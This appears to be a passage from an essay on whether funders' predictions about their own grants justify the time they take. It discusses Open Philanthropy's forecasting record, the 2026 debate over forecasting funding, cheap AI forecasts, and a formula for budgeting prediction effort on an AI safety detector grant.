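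For grant A, the investigator could add a prediction about the unwanted effect:

> By December 31, 2030, a developer or research group will report using the detector's methods to make a model more capable or cheaper to train.

If this comes true, it doesn't lower her score as long as she gave it a sensible probability. The funder learns whether its staff foresee such effects, but not whether the grant did more good than harm. To judge the harm, the funder would also have to know how soon someone else would have found the same methods, and no source can settle that.

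The wording of the other predictions can make the problem worse. A funder that counts only published code encourages the team to release details that might help others train more capable models or train a model to evade the detector. A1 therefore measures whether the team shares the detector with three outside groups, and the team can keep the code private.

The investigator should decide in advance what she would do if the unwanted use came before the intended one. She might refuse to renew grant A if developers had used its methods to improve their models and nobody had yet run the detector as a safety check. That decision will be harder to make once the team is well known and its papers are widely cited.

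## Do the predictions repay the time they take?

Predictions that take a few minutes are probably worth the effort, and a large grant can justify spending many hours on them. But no funder appears to have published evidence that predicting the results of its grants led it to make better grants.

### What predictions cost

Most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts took seconds or minutes to make. At two minutes each, the 2,850 predictions its staff had made by March 2022 would have taken 95 hours, or about two and a half working weeks over six years. Prieto explains that the funder couldn't make busy investigators switch to a separate app, so it also needed a process for copying predictions from grant write-ups into a database. Investigators then had to spend time finding out what had happened.

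In late 2020 Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many AI safety projects, said that the fund hadn't historically forecast the outcomes of its grants. He had made forecasts for LessWrong, a discussion site he helped run, and a set that felt useful for assessing the site's performance usually took him at least 5 to 10 hours. In his experience, five people who readily disagree need a long time to agree on wording that makes sense to all of them. He doubted that the fund could do this for many grants. The person who had asked about forecasts replied that the five needn't agree, because each could forecast whichever version they preferred. Somebody would still have to write and judge several versions, though.

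One of Habryka's colleagues pointed out that the fund already gave each grant a score from −5 to +5, where 0 means no impact. He hoped the scores would later show whether the fund should back projects that excited only one manager or insist on broader agreement. A score takes seconds to record, but nobody can mark "+3" true or false. Another participant suggested predicting whether a trusted outsider would, a year later, rate their excitement about the grant at 7 out of 10 or higher. This prediction takes little longer to record than a score, and the fund can resolve it by emailing the outsider.

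The Long-Term Future Fund doesn't appear to have published any grant forecasts since. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* reports that a sister fund compares its predictions with real outcomes. *Animal Welfare Fund payout recommendations* adds that the sister fund's managers have begun to make rough cost-effectiveness estimates more often. For grants that are hard to quantify, they occasionally put a number on the expected result and ask whether they would pay that much for it.

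If Open Philanthropy had spent 5 to 10 hours on the predictions for each of its roughly 500 write-ups, the work would have taken one person about two years instead of two and a half weeks. A funder could justify the extra time only if it led to better grants.

### What the time buys

The published records are mostly about accuracy. Prieto notes that Open Philanthropy's Brier score of 0.217 is close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers achieved in the first year of the Good Judgment Project. The volunteers answered different questions, however. Muehlhauser's view implies that a better score would require much more time per forecast. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure this would be worthwhile, because good calibration is already fairly useful and takes much less time.

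A forecast, however accurate, improves a grant only if somebody acts on it. Prieto reported that some of his colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, partly because they were disconnected from decisions. Funders mainly hope for clearer communication, earlier warning and accountability, but there is little evidence that any of these benefits has changed a decision.

#### Clearer communication

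Stating a probability can expose a disagreement before the funder commits any money. The executive director of the Swift Centre, which helps organizations use forecasts, argues in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that the real benefit comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart. An investigator might give grant A's detector a 30% chance of uptake while her manager says 70%. They may then discover that by "uptake" she means use in a published safety evaluation and he means a private trial.

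The evidence for this benefit is testimony. An employee of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Nearly everyone the employee interviewed valued the process of finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open, and regarded good forecasts as something like a side effect. Nobody has measured whether funders that write predictions make different grants.

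#### Earlier warning

A missed milestone can serve as a warning only if someone checks for it on time. Open Philanthropy usually didn't score an active grant's predictions until a renewal, which is late for a warning. GiveWell's warning about its chlorine dispensers came from a separate study, not from its forecast. A funder that wants an early warning should put the date of each important milestone in someone's calendar.

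#### Accountability

Open Philanthropy gave each investigator a dashboard that compared their stated probabilities with the results. Staff had been overconfident about their surest claims, so Prieto suggested that the typical forecaster lower the probabilities of predictions that feel "almost certain". This advice is easy to follow and improves forecasts, but it doesn't necessarily improve grants.

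Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports encouraging early results from the funder's effective giving program as it expands. Those results may have influenced the decision to expand, but the funder could have counted the money its grantees raised without predicting the amount.

### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund is poor evidence about whether grantmakers' predictions about their own grants are worth making. The fund had paid for forecasting platforms, research and tournaments. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down. It had planned to award $8–10 million for AI tools that support forecasting and sound reasoning, but now expected to support fewer projects. The fund closed on March 30, and Coefficient Giving gives no reason on the fund's page. It still makes some forecasting grants through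 other programs, and its grantmakers still make predictions about their own grants.

That spring, a former top-ranked forecaster on the site Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For other causes, he could point to hens that had left their cages and families that had escaped poverty, but he could not point to a case where "this forecasting happened, and now we have made demonstrably better decisions". He suspected that people keep forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

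Most of the money he criticized went to platforms and research, so his argument doesn't directly apply to an investigator who spends ten minutes on a prediction table. But his test still applies, and a funder that has made predictions for several years should be able to name a grant it rejected, changed or ended because of a prediction.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. He agreed with many of the concerns but said that much of the institute's influence on decision-makers was confidential. He said its research had directly informed Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, and he also described an indirect effect. In a tournament on threats to humanity, forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Another finding was that progress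 on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The institute was told that these findings had played a role in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better benchmarks.

This is some evidence that forecasts can influence what a funder pays for, but it comes from the organization that produced the forecasts and concerns a whole program, not predictions about a single grant. A decision can also change without getting better. One commenter on the original post said research on the difficulty of growing meat from cells had moved millions of dollars towards alternatives such as cage-free campaigns. Another doubted that it had changed people's minds in the right direction.

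A third commenter, who studies forecasts of research results, was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions in that field. A funder could run a similar trial on its own grants. It would ask for predictions in a random half of its draft write-ups, then compare how often the people who approve grants reject or change the proposals in each group. If they normally rejected or changed 10% of proposals, the funder would need about 200 write-ups in each group to detect a rise to 20%. The trial would show whether predictions affect decisions, but the funder would still have to evaluate the grants to learn whether the decisions were better.

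### What cheap AI forecasts change

FutureSearch's 54 forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals cost $57, or about a dollar each. But people also had to choose an outcome for each proposal, and they will have to judge the results in 2029. If each task takes half an hour per proposal and an investigator's time costs $100 an hour, this work comes to 18 hours and $1,800, more than 30 times the cost of the forecasts. AI systems can help with the drafting and judging too, but people still need to decide which outcome matters and check difficult verdicts.

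The forecasts also don't replace investigating a grant. FutureSearch made them without contacting the applicants, and it warns that its forecaster gives too little attention to red flags that barely affect the predicted outcome. Poor financial controls, for example, might not stop a government from citing an applicant's work, but they could be a good reason to refuse the grant.

Cheap forecasts may be most useful as a second opinion. Claude gave the GPAI Policy Lab better odds than FutureSearch's forecaster did, and it had found two facts that the forecaster missed. The lab's chief executive was an appointed expert on a panel advising the EU on its AI law, and the EU had begun enforcing relevant rules in August 2026. An investigator comparing the two answers would have learned both facts for a few dollars and could then have checked whether they mattered.

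It is less clear whether AI forecasts are accurate enough to replace an investigator's own. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Professional forecasters outscored AI systems in all four, although one of the gaps could easily have been chance. Professionals were still ahead of individual AI forecasters on the newer leaderboard the paper describes. Models have improved quickly since those comparisons, and Coefficient Giving expected AI systems to match or beat the best human forecasters soon.

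Tests on short-term questions can't settle whether predicting the results of grants with delayed effects is worth the time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, have results so far, and that those are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how AI forecasters compare with people. Still, a system that predicts next month's events well may be much worse at predicting whether anyone will use a deception detector in 2030.

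The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and to let users upload confidential documents. The uploads would help funders, whose grant files are often confidential. With cheaper forecasts, most of the cost would come from choosing the claims and resolving them.

### How much effort does a grant deserve?

A funder can set a budget by estimating how much the predictions are likely to improve its decisions. Let *M* be the money that the predictions could still redirect, *p* the chance that they change the decision, and *g* the improvement if they do, as a share of that money's value. The predictions are then worth:

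$$\text{Value} = M \times p \times g$$

Suppose the predictions have a 2% chance of changing a decision, and a changed decision makes the money 10% more valuable. They are worth 0.2% of the grant, and the funder should spend no more than that on writing and settling them:

| | $50,000 grant | $5 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum budget | $100 | $10,000 |
| Staff time at $100 an hour | 1 hour | 100 hours |
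| Cost of a 5-to-10-hour set, as a share of the grant | 1–2% | 0.01–0.02% |

The 2% and the 10% are guesses, since no funder has measured either. If the chance of changing a decision is only 0.2%, the time worth spending falls to six minutes for the small grant and ten hours for the large one. Under either assumption, Habryka's set would therefore take too long for the small grant but not for the large one. Open Philanthropy averaged about one prediction per $1 million, so a typical $5 million grant would have had around five, and its staff probably spent less than an hour writing them, which looks like too little.

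Suppose the $50,000 pays one researcher to test deception detectors for six months. The investigator could spend 20 minutes predicting whether the researcher will publish the results by a certain date and whether anyone outside the project will build on them within two years. She would keep the other 40 minutes for settling these predictions. If the researcher never applies again, how the predictions turned out can inform only decisions about similar people. A fund that makes 100 such grants might do better to spend ten hours, or six minutes per grant, on one shared prediction, such as the share of recipients who will still work on AI safety after two years.

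For the $5 million grant, 100 hours is an upper limit. The investigator could start with about ten hours, identify the few claims that would reverse her decision if they were false, and ask five colleagues for independent probabilities. The commenter who was planning the trial reports that five forecasts provide much of the benefit of a larger crowd. The colleagues could then discuss the claim they disagree on most. She should also reserve some of the budget for settling the predictions, perhaps $5,000 towards an outside test.

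Whether she should continue depends on how likely more research is to change her decision. Suppose the grant is worth making only if it creates at least a 20% chance that an AI developer will use the detector, and she puts the chance at 24%. Two more days of research, at a cost of $1,600, might move her estimate to 14% or 34% with equal probability. At 14%, the grant would return only 70 cents of value per dollar, so refusing it would save $1.5 million. The research has a 50% chance of producing that saving, so it is worth $750,000. If her estimate were 60% and the research could move it only to 50% or 70%, she would make the grant either way, so the research would be worth nothing for this decision and she should spend the two days on another claim.
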